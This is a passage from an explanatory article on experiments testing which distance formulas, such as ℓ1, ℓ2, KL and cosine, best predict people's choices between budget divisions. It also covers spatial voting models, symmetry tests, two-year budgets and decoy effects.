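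With four issues, the results fit a single order, from best to worst: cosine, KL, ℓ2, ℓ1, Leontief. Cosine leads KL by only one person, and its 25–14 lead over ℓ2 could also be luck, since a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in nine. The leads of KL and ℓ2 over ℓ1 are much too large to be luck.

The 22–2 result for ℓ2 over ℓ1 suggests that people prefer several moderate gaps to one large one. Suppose someone's ideal is [25, 25, 25, 25]. The budget [40, 25, 25, 10] is closer to it than [35, 35, 15, 15] under ℓ1 (30 against 40), but slightly farther under ℓ2 (21.2 against 20) because its gaps are 15 on two issues instead of 10 on all four. It is also farther under KL. Leontief, which considers only the most underfunded issue relative to the ideal, did worst. Many people seem to dislike leaving an issue badly underfunded but still care what happens to the others.

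Adding up each formula's perfect matches across its four polls gives a different picture of KL and ℓ2:

| Formula | Perfect matches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 110 of 323 | 34% |
| ℓ2 | 65 of 250 | 26% |
| KL | 64 of 254 | 25% |
| ℓ1 | 36 of 334 | 11% |
| Leontief | 21 of 255 | 8% |

Over all the polls, KL and ℓ2 had the same total number of perfect matches. Amster and colleagues remark that ℓ2 did much worse than KL, but that is true only of the poll that compared the two directly, which KL won 13–1. ℓ2 had more perfect matches than KL against ℓ1 and against cosine, and the same number against Leontief. The totals should not settle the matter either, because each poll has different questions and mostly different people, and a match in a poll with easy pairs counts as much as a match in one with hard pairs.

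The number of issues affects how hard the pairs are. Only one of the 93 people in the three-issue comparisons among KL, ℓ1 and ℓ2 matched a formula perfectly. The researchers think these participants saw little difference between the options. They report average pair scores below 0.1 with three issues, about 0.14 with four and about 0.17 with five. With more issues, the algorithm has more budgets to choose from and can find clearer disagreements, but people also have more numbers to compare.

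The researchers tried two other models. The first, which they call Anti-Leontief, scores a budget by its most overfunded issue, and almost nobody's choices fitted it even loosely. The second, proposed by Laurent Gourvès and colleagues in 2025, counts how many issues get at least their ideal amount, and about half of the responses contradicted it. The researchers could identify only one person who followed ℓ1 perfectly, a participant whose own theoretical paper assumes ℓ1. This participant took the poll comparing ℓ1 with Leontief and chose the ℓ1 option every time.

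### How many people really use one of the formulas?

The 58% who matched neither formula in their poll might have been following one of the other three. For example, someone who always chose by ℓ2 could agree with KL on some pairs and Leontief on others. Combining the polls would give a better estimate.

Anyone who follows ℓ2 exactly matches it perfectly in every poll that includes it. The share of ℓ2 followers therefore can't exceed the lowest share of perfect matches in any of those polls, which was 1 of 60 people in the poll against KL. The same reasoning gives limits of 17% for cosine, 16% for KL, 3% for Leontief and 1% for ℓ1. The five limits add up to about 40%, so at least 60% of people did not follow any of the five formulas exactly. Counting everyone who matched a formula on at least nine of the ten pairs raises the combined limit to about 55%.

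These limits assume that the polls drew similar people, and some depend on very small numbers. Still, they show that a perfect match with a distance measure can be weak evidence that a participant used it. In the poll against ℓ1, 34% of participants matched ℓ2 on every pair, but the poll against KL suggests that very few of them were using ℓ2.

A much simpler habit can sometimes produce a perfect match. Take a participant with the most popular three-issue ideal, [40, 30, 30]. Let D be the amount by which a budget exceeds her ideal for defence, which is negative if it falls short, and let d be the budget's ℓ2 distance from her ideal. Its cosine similarity is then

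(3400 + 10D) / √(3400 × (3400 + d² + 20D)).

For this participant, cosine similarity depends only on the ℓ2 distance and the amount for defence. So whenever cosine and ℓ2 disagree about two budgets whose amounts are multiples of 5, cosine ranks the one with more for defence higher. For example, cosine ranks [80, 10, 10] above [10, 30, 60], and ℓ2 does the reverse. On such pairs, she will match cosine perfectly if she always picks the budget with more for defence, and ℓ2 perfectly if she always picks the one with less. She can follow either rule without comparing the budgets with her ideal.

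This may be why 23 of the 32 people in the three-issue poll matched either cosine or ℓ2 perfectly, even though the two formulas are similar. Some of them may just have had firm views about defence. The four-issue polls can't distinguish the formulas for people whose ideal is an even split, the most common ideal with four issues. Cosine and ℓ2 rank every budget identically for these people, so the algorithm has no pairs to show them on which the formulas disagree.

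### Can mistakes explain the poor fit?

As with the blends, Amster and colleagues recalculated the four-issue results while forgiving mistakes between similar options. With a threshold of 5%, three more people are consistent with one of the two formulas. Raising it to 10% adds another three, and raising it to 15% adds another 20, for a total of 322 of 708 people (45%).

The effect is small partly because the algorithm looks for pairs that are far apart in both rankings, so few of them are likely to be similar enough for the allowance to apply. In one poll, though, the allowance matters a good deal. Six of the 20 people added at 15% follow ℓ2 in its comparison with KL, which changes the score from 13–1 to 13–7. KL's clearest advantage over ℓ2 therefore depends heavily on how we treat choices between similar budgets.

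Allowing one mistake on any pair adds more people. Another 81 matched a formula on nine pairs out of ten, which raises the total to 53%.

But occasional slips can't explain the rest. Suppose everyone followed one of the two formulas in their poll and slipped on 9% of questions, the rate estimated above for the blend poll. About 39% of people would then match a formula perfectly, close to the actual 42%. Only about 5% would depart from it on three or more pairs, but 34% did.

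Most people were not choosing at random either. Someone choosing at random would split ten choices evenly between the formulas about 25% of the time, but only 8% of participants did so, so at most about a third of participants could have been choosing at random. That third could include people who saw no real difference between the options or who were not paying attention. The others who matched neither formula must have been weighing something that neither captures, such as a particular concern for one ministry.

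The ranking of the formulas may also depend on the setting. In the small three-issue comparison of KL and ℓ2, most of the consistent participants favoured KL for the national budget but ℓ2 for a municipal one.

### Letting people adjust a budget

Another way to learn how people judge budgets is to let them change one. In *Iterative Local Voting for Collective Decision-making in Continuous Spaces*, Garg, Kamble and colleagues (2017) had people take turns adjusting the US federal budget. Each person saw the current budget and changed it to the version they thought best, within a limit on how far they could move it. After every ten people, the researchers updated the budget using the average of their answers. They also gradually tightened the limit.

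The comparison covered three kinds of limit. An ℓ1 limit caps the sum of the changes, so a larger change to one item leaves less for the others. An ℓ2 limit caps the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ∞ limit caps each change separately, so people can move every item by the full amount.

In theory, the right limit depends on how people measure distance. If they judge budgets by ℓ1 distance, an ℓ∞ limit leads to the budget that minimises their average distance. The same is true of an ℓ2 limit if they use ℓ2 distance, and of an ℓ1 limit if they use ℓ∞ distance. The researchers could therefore learn something about people's preferences by seeing which limits lead to a stable result.

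More than 2,000 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, adjusted income tax and spending on defence, on healthcare, and on transport, science and education. For each kind of limit, three separate groups, each of about 200 people, worked from two starting budgets, making six runs.

Under the ℓ∞ limit, all six runs quickly reached the same budget. Under the ℓ2 limit, each group's two runs converged, but the groups settled on two different budgets. Under the ℓ1 limit, even runs by the same people didn't always reach the same budget.

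Garg and colleagues take the success of the ℓ∞ limit as evidence that people have *decomposable* preferences, meaning that they judge each item separately and add up the results. If so, the ℓ∞ limit should lead to the median ideal amount for each item. The final budgets came close to the medians of the ideal amounts that a separate group stated, except for healthcare.

This does not show which decomposable formula people use. ℓ1 is decomposable, as is KL when the total is fixed, and ℓ2 produces the same choices as the sum of squared gaps, which is also decomposable. The failure of the ℓ2 limit is more informative, because that limit should have worked for people who use ℓ2. According to the researchers' proofs, it should also have worked for people who add up gaps and give some items more weight than others. The experiment is therefore evidence against both of these simple models, unless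 people found the ℓ2 limit too hard to use, which is possible because it took them longer than the other two limits.

How people adjusted individual items suggests why the simple models might fail. Under the ℓ∞ limit, moving one item doesn't restrict how far the others can move, so anyone far from their ideal on an item should move it by the full allowance. Many people barely moved such items. Even among those who wrote long explanations of their choices, only about 40% used the full allowance. People moved the two items they had rated most important by 74% of the allowance on average, compared with 61% for the two least important. Garg and colleagues conclude that people are nearly indifferent over wide ranges, especially on items they care less about.

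If the Israeli participants had similar ranges of indifference, they would have answered many questions almost arbitrarily, and no formula that counts every point of difference would fit their answers well. But inertia may explain some of the apparent indifference, since leaving a slider where it is takes no effort. When the researchers asked people for their ideal amounts, the most common answer for every item was the slider's starting position.

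The experiment also differs from the Israeli polls in that the total was not fixed. Someone could raise defence spending without cutting healthcare if they accepted a larger deficit. This makes it easier to judge each item separately than when every increase requires a cut.

### Distance in research on elections

Political scientists have long used similar formulas to explain votes. In a *spatial model*, voters and candidates are points on a map of policy positions, and each voter supports the nearest candidate. Researchers usually measure the distance in a straight line, as ℓ2 does. Ozdemir argues in *The Behavioral Foundations of the Spatial Model* that this measure is hard to justify, because there is no obvious reason why people's behaviour should follow geometry.

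If people vote for the candidate closest to them in straight-line distance, we can infer from each vote which side of a line the voter is on, because only positions on one side are closer to the chosen candidate than to the rival. A person's votes in several elections can therefore contradict the model, if no single position is on the right side of every line. *Euclidean Revealed Preferences* reports that a formal test of this kind strongly rejected the model in all three US national elections studied. But people may also vote for a more distant candidate because they think that candidate is more competent, a reason that doesn't apply to choices between budgets.

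The main alternative is *city-block distance* (ℓ1). *Spatial Models, Cognitive Metrics, and Majority Rule Equilibria* (2009) argues that it fits research on human perception better than many of the smooth formulas in common use. Psychologists such as Roger Shepard found that people tend to judge similarity by city-block distance when they can easily attend to each feature separately, as with the size and tilt of a shape. The lines of a budget also seem easy to attend to separately, so we might expect ℓ1 to predict choices between budgets well.

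The Israeli results go against that expectation, since ℓ2 beat ℓ1 by 22–2 with four issues and 11–0 with five. Perhaps people notice the gaps separately but think a large gap does disproportionate harm. People may not judge how good budgets are for the country in the same way they judge how similar two budgets look.

Another long-running dispute is whether a voter's dissatisfaction grows in proportion to distance (*linear loss*) or to its square (*quadratic loss*). Singh (2014) makes a theoretical case for linear loss in *Linear and quadratic utility loss functions in voting behavior research* and compares the two using data on voters in 20 countries. Tiemann (2019) points out in *The shape of utility functions and voter attitudes towards risk* that the choice also has implications for how people react to uncertainty. Suppose a voter wants defence to get 40. One party will certainly give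 it 50, and another is equally likely to give it 45 or 55. The average gap is 10 for both parties, so she is indifferent under linear loss. Under quadratic loss, she prefers the certain 50, because its squared gap is 100 and the other party's average squared gap is 125.

The Israeli polls can't settle this dispute, because they offer only definite budgets. If one budget has a smaller ℓ2 distance than another, it also has a smaller squared distance, so both versions predict the same choice. The *Gaussian* curve, under which satisfaction falls slowly near the ideal, then faster, then levels off far away, also predicts that choice. NOMINATE, a widely used method for placing legislators on a political map from their votes, assumes this curve, as Carroll, Lewis and colleagues (2012) note in *The Structure of Utility in Spatial Models of Voting*. The Gaussian curve also matches the choices and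 abstentions on millions of anonymised ballots from the 2020 US general election better than curves that get steeper or stay equally steep as distance grows.

The shape of the curve could still affect how often people make mistakes. If satisfaction levels off as distance grows, people should choose more erratically between two budgets far from their ideal than between two close to it, even when the difference in distance is the same. A poll could test this by asking each person about matched pairs at several distances and repeating the questions.

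The existing polls show which formula better matches people's choices when two formulas make different predictions, but not how often their predictions would differ. To find out which formula predicts choices best in general, researchers would also need pairs that they had not selected for such differences. Barnes, Blumenau and Lauderdale come closer to this in *Measuring Attitudes towards Public Spending using a Multivariate Tax Summary Experiment*. They offer people in Britain bundles of tax and spending changes that leave the deficit unchanged, and estimate preferences from all the choices together. With the Israeli polling system, researchers could draw pairs at random, fit each formula to some of a person's answers and test how well it predicts the others.

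## Whether issues, cuts and increases count equally

The ℓ1 and ℓ2 distances belong to a family called the *ℓp distances*. To calculate one, we take the size of the gap on each issue, raise it to a power r, add up the results and take the rth root:

(Σ|q_j − p_j|^r)^(1/r).

(Mathematicians usually write the power as p, hence the name, but here p is the ideal budget.) Setting r = 1 gives ℓ1 and r = 2 gives ℓ2. As r grows, the result approaches ℓ∞, the largest single gap. Amster and colleagues looked for features that all these distances share, so that one poll could provide evidence against all of them.

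They tested two symmetry assumptions. *Issue symmetry* means that the formula treats every issue alike, so a gap of 20 counts the same on defence as on health. *Sign symmetry* means that the formula ignores the direction of each gap, so giving an issue 20 too much is as bad as giving it 20 too little.

The other three formulas from the previous section, Leontief, KL and cosine similarity, generally lack both properties. Under Leontief, for example, cutting 15 from an issue with an ideal of 20 is much worse than cutting 15 from one with an ideal of 60, and an increase does no harm in itself. Someone who follows any of these formulas exactly can therefore fail both tests.

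### Rotating and reversing the gaps

Suppose a participant's ideal is [30, 30, 40], and she compares [50, 34, 16] with [20, 25, 55]. The first budget differs from her ideal by [20, 4, −24] and the second by [−10, −5, 15]. We can make a new pair of budgets by shifting both sets of differences along by one or two issues, or by reversing all their signs, and then adding them to her ideal.

| Version | First budget | Its gaps | Second budget | Its gaps |
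|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | [50, 34, 16] | [20, 4, −24] | [20, 25, 55] | [−10, −5, 15] |
| Rotated once | [6, 50, 44] | [−24, 20, 4] | [45, 20, 35] | [15, −10, −5] |
| Rotated twice | [34, 6, 60] | [4, −24, 20] | [25, 45, 30] | [−5, 15, −10] |
| Signs reversed | [10, 26, 64] | [−20, −4, 24] | [40, 35, 25] | [10, 5, −15] |

In every row, the ℓ1 distances are 48 for the first budget and 30 for the second, and the ℓ2 distances are 31.5 and 18.7. The second budget is also nearer under every other ℓp distance, so anyone who follows one of these distances chooses it all four times. Someone who only wants as much as possible for defence chooses the first budget in the first and third rows and the second budget in the other two.

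The issue-symmetry poll has four groups of three questions, each made up of an original pair and its two rotations. The sign-symmetry poll has six groups of two, each made up of an original pair and its reversal. A group is consistent if the participant makes the matching choice every time.

| | Issue symmetry (73 people) | Chance | Sign symmetry (61 people) | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all groups that were consistent | 49% | 25% | 60% | 50% |
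| People consistent in every group | 8 (11%) | 0.4% | 3 (5%) | 1.6% |
| People consistent in all groups or all but one | 24 (33%) | 5% | 16 (26%) | 11% |

Neither issue symmetry nor sign symmetry describes most people, but participants came much closer to issue symmetry when compared with chance. Sign symmetry had a higher share of consistent groups, but its groups contain two answers rather than three, so they are more likely to match by luck.

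Slips alone are unlikely to explain the failures. Suppose everyone followed an ℓp distance but slipped on 9% of questions, the rate estimated earlier for blends. In each poll, about a third of people would be consistent in every group, and about three-quarters in all groups or all but one. The real figures are far lower. Slips may be more common here, though, because the two budgets in a random pair can be almost equally far from a person's ideal.

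The polls can also miss asymmetry. In the example above, the second budget is so much nearer that a participant who minded gaps in defence 30% more than other gaps would still choose it in every row. A consistent group therefore shows only that any asymmetry was too weak to change the answers.

At the other extreme, some people might value each extra unit of defence, education or health at a fixed rate and ignore their ideal. Except in ties, such a person is inconsistent in every group. Her gains from choosing the first budget over the second add up to zero across the three rotations, so she can't prefer the first budget in all three, or the second in all three. Few participants in the issue-symmetry poll can have followed this rule, because only nine of the 73 were inconsistent in all four groups. About 23 would have been if everyone had flipped coins.

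### Two issues with the same ideal amount

People might fail the test of issue symmetry because of the amounts involved, not because of the issues themselves. If someone's ideal is [60, 20, 20], with 60 for defence and 20 for health, cutting either by 15 leaves defence with three-quarters of its ideal amount but health with only a quarter. They could object more strongly to the health cut without caring more about health than defence.

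To separate these explanations, Amster and colleagues ran a follow-up poll with people who had given two issues the same amount. The two options in each choice transfer the same sum between those issues, in opposite directions, and leave any other issues unchanged. For the ideal [40, 30, 30], the first choice is between [40, 33, 27] and [40, 27, 33]. The transfer grows in steps of 3 up to the last choice, between [40, 60, 0] and [40, 0, 60].

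All five formulas predict indifference in these questions, because swapping two issues with the same ideal amount leaves the score unchanged. But 13 of the 31 participants favoured the same issue in all ten answers, and another three did so in nine. Together they make up 52% of the sample, whereas only about 2% of people choosing at random would favour one issue in at least nine answers. Many people therefore care about the issue as well as the amount.

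Some of these participants may still treat issues alike but have an ideal budget that they couldn't enter on the form, which accepts only multiples of 5. For example, someone whose true ideal is [40, 32, 28] might enter [40, 30, 30]. If she judges budgets by their ℓ1 or ℓ2 distance from her true ideal, she will favour education in all ten questions. The researchers could check for this by also asking such people to choose between [40, 30, 30] and [40, 32, 28].

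### Giving each issue its own weight

If gaps matter more on some issues than on others, the obvious repair is to give each issue a weight. The distance, apart from the final root, becomes

Σ a_j |q_j − p_j|^r,

where a_j is larger for the issues on which the person minds gaps more.

To test this, the researchers asked people to rank three budgets at a time. In each budget, one issue is 2x above its ideal amount and the others are x below. If x is negative, one issue takes a large cut and the others get smaller increases. For the ideal [20, 20, 60], these are the budgets when x is 8 and −8:

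| | Large change to issue 1 | Large change to issue 2 | Large change to issue 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large increase (x = 8) | [36, 12, 52] | [12, 36, 52] | [12, 12, 76] |
| Large cut (x = −8) | [4, 28, 68] | [28, 4, 68] | [28, 28, 44] |

Each participant ranks four such sets, since the poll uses two sizes of change in each direction. Under the weighted formula, the best budget always makes the large change to the issue with the smallest weight, and the worst makes the large change to the issue with the largest weight. The ranking should therefore be the same all four times.

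Amster and colleagues report that 12 of 65 participants (18%) were fully consistent. An appendix table instead gives the figure as seven people, or 18.9%, which implies a sample of only 37. Both percentages are far above the 0.5% we would expect from random rankings, but most participants were not fully consistent.

However, the test may have checked for the wrong pattern. An early version of the paper describes an inconsistent participant whose ideal was [20, 20, 60], and who chose [12, 36, 52] over [36, 12, 52] and [28, 4, 68] over [4, 28, 68]. Both times, the chosen budget differed most from the ideal on the second issue rather than the first, as the weighted formula predicts for someone who gives the first issue more weight.

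These answers count as inconsistent because the polling software reverses the rankings of large cuts before comparing them with the rankings of large increases. To be consistent, a participant must want the same issue to receive the large increase and to escape the large cut. We would expect someone with clear priorities to answer this way, but it contradicts the weighted formula, under which a large increase for the most important issue is as bad as a large cut. If the software scored all 65 participants this way, the 12 who passed had fixed priorities, and anyone who followed the weighted formula exactly would have failed. The researchers could rescore the original rankings to find out how many people followed it.

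The paper offers a different explanation, that this participant would not let one issue fall below 12. It identifies this as the third issue, but that issue gets at least 44 in all of these budgets. The numbers fit the first issue, which gets 12 in a budget the participant accepted and 4 in one they rejected.

### Giving cuts and increases different weights

People might instead mind cuts more than increases, whichever issue they affect. The early version of the paper suggests a formula with one weight, a, for every unit of cuts and another, b, for every unit of increases:

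a × (total cuts) + b × (total increases).

With a fixed total budget, these weights don't affect how budgets are ranked. Every unit taken from one issue goes to another, so total cuts equal total increases, and each is half the ℓ1 distance. The formula therefore equals the ℓ1 distance multiplied by (a + b)/2. Weighting cuts ten times as heavily as increases gives the same ranking as weighting them equally.

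Weighting cuts and increases differently matters only if dissatisfaction grows faster or slower than the gap. Suppose someone's dissatisfaction grows with the square of each gap, and she gives cuts more weight than increases. She will prefer two cuts of 6 and one increase of 12 to one cut of 12 and two increases of 6.

The poll offers this kind of choice. In each pair, one budget makes a large cut to one issue and shares the money equally between the others. The alternative makes an equally large increase to the same issue and takes the money equally from the others. The poll does this for each issue at four sizes of change. For the ideal [40, 30, 30], these are the four pairs for health:

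| Size | Large cut to health | Large increase for health |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | [43, 33, 24] | [37, 27, 36] |
| 12 | [46, 36, 18] | [34, 24, 42] |
| 18 | [49, 39, 12] | [31, 21, 48] |
| 24 | [52, 42, 6] | [28, 18, 54] |

A person with one weight for cuts and another for increases should choose the large cut in all twelve pairs or the large increase in all twelve. None of the 65 participants did, and even the most one-sided chose the same kind of change in only ten pairs.

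This is good evidence against the version that squares the gaps, but no evidence against the simpler formula. In the first row of the table, for example, both budgets contain cuts of 6 and increases of 6, so the simpler formula scores them equally whatever the weights. Someone who followed it would have no preference in any of the twelve pairs. If she answered at random, she would make the same kind of choice in all twelve only about once in 2,000 polls.

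Amster and colleagues also propose a model in which each issue has one weight for increases and another for cuts. They could not test it directly, but its simplest version makes two predictions about these questions. On any one issue, a person should make the same choice at all four sizes of change, because doubling the change doubles the advantage of the budget she prefers. And except in ties, she can't choose the large cut on every issue, or the large increase on every issue, because the cut's advantages over the increase add up to zero across the three issues. So nobody should choose the same kind of change in all twelve pairs.

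The second prediction fits the result for all 65 participants. On the first prediction, the early version of the paper reports that 11 of 33 people made the same choice at every size on all three issues, whereas 0.2% would do so by chance. Another seven were one answer away. At least eight of the 11 preferred a large increase in defence to a large cut, and at least ten preferred a large cut in education to a large increase. These results give this model more support than either kind of weight has alone, though the researchers call them inconclusive.

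### Choices that switch once

Many people switched their answers as the size of the change grew, but in an orderly way. Of the 65 participants, 35 (54%) switched at most once on all three issues, compared with the 12.5% expected if everyone had chosen by coin flip.

A minimum acceptable amount would produce a single switch. Suppose someone with the ideal [40, 30, 30] would like more money for defence and education, but thinks the health service needs at least 15. In the table above, she chooses the cut to health in the first two pairs, where health still gets 24 or 18. In the last two it would get only 12 or 6, so she chooses the increase. No fixed weights can reproduce this switch, though her reason for it is clear.

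The researchers suggest a smoother model that also allows one switch. It raises increases to one power and cuts to another, so one kind of change can matter more when both are small and the other when both are large. The poll results can't distinguish this model from a strict minimum. Because the polls used four sizes, a switch between two of them could come from a sharp threshold somewhere in that gap or from a gradual change in what matters most. Follow-up questions with smaller steps around each person's switching point would help, especially in two versions with different ideal amounts for the other issues. A person with a strict minimum for health should switch at about the same health budget in both versions.

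The pattern is also easy to break by accident. If someone wants to make the same choice at all four sizes but makes a mistake at the second or third, her answers switch twice. The other 30 participants may therefore include people whose preferences are just as orderly.

### Getting enough money

In *Satisfactory Budget Division*, Gourvès, Lampis and colleagues (2025) assume that people judge a budget only by whether projects get minimum amounts. Each person says how much money every project needs. She is satisfied with a budget if at least a given number of projects, τ, get the amount she asked for, and dissatisfied otherwise.

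In their example, four library employees divide money between books, DVDs and records. Carl asks for 60% for books, 10% for DVDs and 30% for records, while Diana asks for 30%, 10% and 60%. If τ is 2 and the library decides on 30%, 60% and 10%, Diana is satisfied because books and DVDs both get at least the share she asked for. Carl is dissatisfied because only DVDs get the share he asked for. The model treats a budget that falls just short of satisfying Carl the same as one that gives him almost nothing he wanted.

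This crudeness allows Gourvès and colleagues to prove a strong guarantee. If τ is half the number of projects, there is always someone whose own request would satisfy more than half of the group. This is because, for any two people, at least one person's request must meet or exceed the other's on half or more of the projects. Across all pairs, somebody's request must therefore satisfy at least half of the other people, and it also satisfies the person who made it.

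The version that Amster and colleagues tested counts the issues that get at least their ideal amount, rather than recording only whether enough issues do. Theorists use a similar count when people vote for whole projects. *A Framework for Approval-based Budgeting Methods* (2018) lists several ways to measure a voter's satisfaction, including the number of funded projects she approves of and whether there is at least one.

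The twelve pairs with large cuts and increases are a good test of the count. With three issues, a large cut leaves two issues above their ideal amounts, while a large increase leaves only one. The count therefore favours the large cut in every pair, as does the original model if τ is 2. Participants chose the large cut 50.5% of the time, about what would be expected by chance.

The results for blends are also evidence against both models. Blending leaves the same issues short of money, so it cannot reduce their number or satisfy someone who was dissatisfied. Both models therefore predict no preference between a random budget and its blend, but participants chose the blend 88% of the time.

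This evidence alone does not justify rejecting the original model, which is based on a different question. Gourvès and colleagues define a request as the amount of new money that would bring a project up to an acceptable standard, so a small request can mean that the project is already in good shape. The Israeli participants instead stated their ideal division of the whole budget. Someone who would ideally give health 30 may think that 20 is enough. A proper test would collect these minimum amounts separately.

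### Budgets for two years

All ℓp distances, including those with separate weights for each issue, share another property, the *triangle inequality*. It says that going somewhere directly is never longer than going by way of somewhere else. If x and y are two sets of gaps, and ‖x‖ is the length of x, then

‖x + y‖ ≤ ‖x‖ + ‖y‖.

A choice between two single-year budgets compares one distance with another, so it can't test a rule about the sum of two distances. Amster and colleagues therefore asked about budgets for two consecutive years. If people judge each year by its distance from their ideal and add up the results, their choices will show how they weigh one large distance against two smaller ones.

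But people might not add up the years like this. They might be content with too little for health this year if health gets too much next year. The researchers therefore ran a preliminary poll with 39 people, using three kinds of question. These are the choices for someone whose ideal is [50, 30, 20]:

| Question | First option | Second option | People who always chose the first option |
|---|---|---|---|
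| When to have the ideal | [50, 30, 20], then [40, 25, 35] | [40, 25, 35], then [50, 30, 20] | 24 |
| How to follow a poor first year | [40, 25, 35], then [50, 30, 20] | [40, 25, 35], then [60, 35, 5] | 27 |
| How to prepare for a poor second year | [50, 30, 20], then [40, 25, 35] | [60, 35, 5], then [40, 25, 35] | 26 |

In the last two questions, the second option makes the two years average out to the ideal. About two-thirds of participants never chose it in four attempts, so they don't seem to let one year's errors cancel out the other's. They may be adding up distances, but someone who judges a pair of years only by the better one would make the same choices.

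Answers to the first question show that people don't weight the years equally. A simple sum would be the same in either order, but 24 of the 39 people always wanted their ideal budget first. A sum that gives more weight to the first year would explain this.

The main poll opened with two questions that screened out people who balanced one year against the other. The remaining questions offered a choice between one large deviation from the ideal and two smaller ones. For example, if the ideal is [30, 30, 40], the large deviation [−20, 10, 10] can be split into [−10, 10, 0] and [−10, 0, 10].

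| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total ℓ1 | Total ℓ2 | Total squared ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | [30, 30, 40] | [10, 40, 50] | 40 | **24.5** | 600 |
| Spread out | [20, 40, 40] | [20, 30, 50] | 40 | 28.3 | **400** |

Bold figures mark the better option. Someone who adds up ℓ1 distances is indifferent, while someone who adds up ℓ2 distances prefers one perfect year and one bad one. By the triangle inequality, this concentrated option can never have a larger total distance than the other option.

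In 63% of their answers, the 88 participants chose to spread the deviation from their ideal budget over both years. This is more striking given their impatience, because the concentrated option always gave them their ideal budget in the first year and delayed the bad one until the second.

Amster and colleagues report that 17 of the 88 people (19%) met their criterion for satisfying the triangle inequality. But the breakdown in their appendix suggests that this figure counts everyone who made the same kind of choice at least 11 times out of 12, whether they favoured concentrating the deviation or spreading it out. Thirteen of the 17 favoured spreading it out, which is the opposite of what the inequality implies, and only four chose the concentrated option every time. Among the 44 people who made the same kind of choice at least nine times, 37 favoured spreading and seven favoured concentration.

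The researchers conclude that distances like ℓ2 may not represent people's preferences well, but this doesn't follow for choices within a single year. The ℓ2 and squared ℓ2 distances always agree about those choices, and disagree about the two-year choice in the table. A person could always choose the one-year budget with the smaller ℓ2 distance and still prefer two moderately bad years to one very bad year, because her dissatisfaction grows faster than the distance. Two-year choices can therefore provide evidence about the quadratic loss described earlier.

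However, even quadratic loss may not explain the answers. The published procedure splits a deviation [x₁, x₂, x₃] into [x₁, 0, −x₁] and [0, x₂, −x₂], then does the same after rotating the original deviation. It would split [−20, 10, 10] into [−20, 0, 20] and [0, 10, −10]. This "spread out" option has a total squared distance of 800 + 200 = 1,000, compared with 600 for the concentrated one. Only one rotation in three produces a split like the one in the table, so someone who adds up squared ℓ2 distances should choose the spread-out option in about a third of the questions, rather than the observed 63%.

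If the software followed this procedure, many participants must have judged the two years in some other way. They may have liked that the spread-out option keeps one issue at its ideal amount in each year, whereas the concentrated option changes all three issues in the second year. Separating the answers by type of split would show whether people favoured spreading only when it reduced the total squared distance.

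## Decoys, earlier questions and the way the question is put

Every formula tested above scores a budget using only the budget itself and the person's ideal. If people judged budgets this way, their choice between two budgets would not depend on what else was on offer or what they had just been asked. Experiments on other kinds of choice suggest that both can affect what people choose. If the same is true of budgets, some of the inconsistency in a budget poll may come from the poll's design.

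### Building a decoy for budgets

A *decoy* is an added option that is clearly worse than one of the others but not worse than the rest. It may draw people towards the option that beats it. As an illustration, suppose a person's ideal is [40, 30, 30]:

| Budget | Gaps from the ideal | ℓ1 distance |
|---|---|---|
| A = [50, 30, 20] | [10, 0, −10] | 20 |
| B = [40, 20, 40] | [0, −10, 10] | 20 |
| D = [55, 30, 15] | [15, 0, −15] | 30 |

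D is worse than A on defence and health, and no better on education. But D is better than B on education, so choosing between D and B involves a trade-off. D is therefore a decoy for A.

Suppose 50 of 100 people choose A over B, and 60 of another 100 choose A when D is available too. Unless the two groups differ by chance, fixed rankings can't explain this. Anyone who ranks A first among the three must also rank it above B, so adding D can reduce the number who choose A but never increase it. Economists call this property *regularity*. It holds even if everyone has a different ranking, or if people perceive each budget with random errors of the kind Thurstone described.

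The test has to use A's share of all the choices, not just its share against B. If ten of B's 50 supporters switched to D and nobody else changed, A's share against B would rise from 50% to 56% (50 of 90). That is compatible with fixed rankings, because those ten people may rank D first, B second and A last.

Ties are another complication, because someone who adds up gaps is indifferent between A and B and can let D break the tie without contradicting herself. A tougher test would replace B with [40, 25, 35], which is only 10 away from the ideal. D still beats this budget on education, but it would now have to draw people towards A even though A is farther from their ideal.

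D also makes A the middle option. Defence gets 40 in B, 50 in A and 55 in D, while health gets 40, 20 and 15. People often favour a middle option, which is called the *compromise effect*. Using [55, 25, 20] as the decoy would help separate the two explanations. A still beats it and B still doesn't, but its amount for education lies between A's and B's, so A is no longer in the middle on every issue.

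The random budgets in the blend poll are not decoys, although they can look like them. A decoy needs at least two other options to act on, and each question in that poll had only two options in all. The poll could have asked someone to choose between D and A, since A is a blend of one-third the ideal and two-thirds D. But without B in the question, D could not have changed anyone's choice between A and B. The Israeli poll that asked people to rank three budgets had no decoys either, because each budget made its large change to a different issue, so none was worse than another on every issue.

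A budget in one pair might still act as a decoy for the next pair. A screenshot published by Amster and colleagues shows two consecutive pairs on the same page, so participants could easily have compared budgets across questions.

### Do decoys work?

Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported the effect in 1982. They asked students to choose between products such as cars, restaurants and beers, and found that adding a decoy tended to increase the share who chose the product that beat it. In 1997, Kaisa Herne found in experiments that decoys and the compromise effect also influenced people's choices between hypothetical public policies.

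Later researchers found that the effect is fragile. In 2014, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin argued that it depends on describing every feature with a number, such as a toaster oven's score for durability. The effect usually disappeared when people could taste a drink, or when a photograph showed the quality of a hotel room. That year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported that only 11 of their 91 attempts produced a reliable effect. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that researchers should not expect decoys to work when people already have strong preferences or don't notice that one option beats another.

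Decoys work best when each option is a short list of numbers, as in a budget poll. But it may be harder to see that one budget is better than another, because a lower price is better for almost everyone, while 20 for health is better than 15 only for someone whose ideal is higher. Still, participants usually chose the blend over the random budget, so most can probably recognise a decoy as the worse option.

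Neither these experiments nor the Israeli polls tested decoys on divisions of a fixed budget. A direct test could assign people at random to three groups. The first would choose between A and B, the second would also see D, and the third would see A, B and [40, 15, 45], a decoy for B. If decoys work, A should be most popular in the second group and least popular in the third. With one question per person, reliably detecting a difference of ten percentage points between two groups would take about 400 people in each, several times as many as in a typical Israeli poll.

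Someone who changes their choice because of a decoy violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a rule that Bayle and colleagues retested in their online experiment. Their results suggest that some people would consider such a choice a mistake if they saw their answers with and without the decoy side by side.

### How one pair can affect the next

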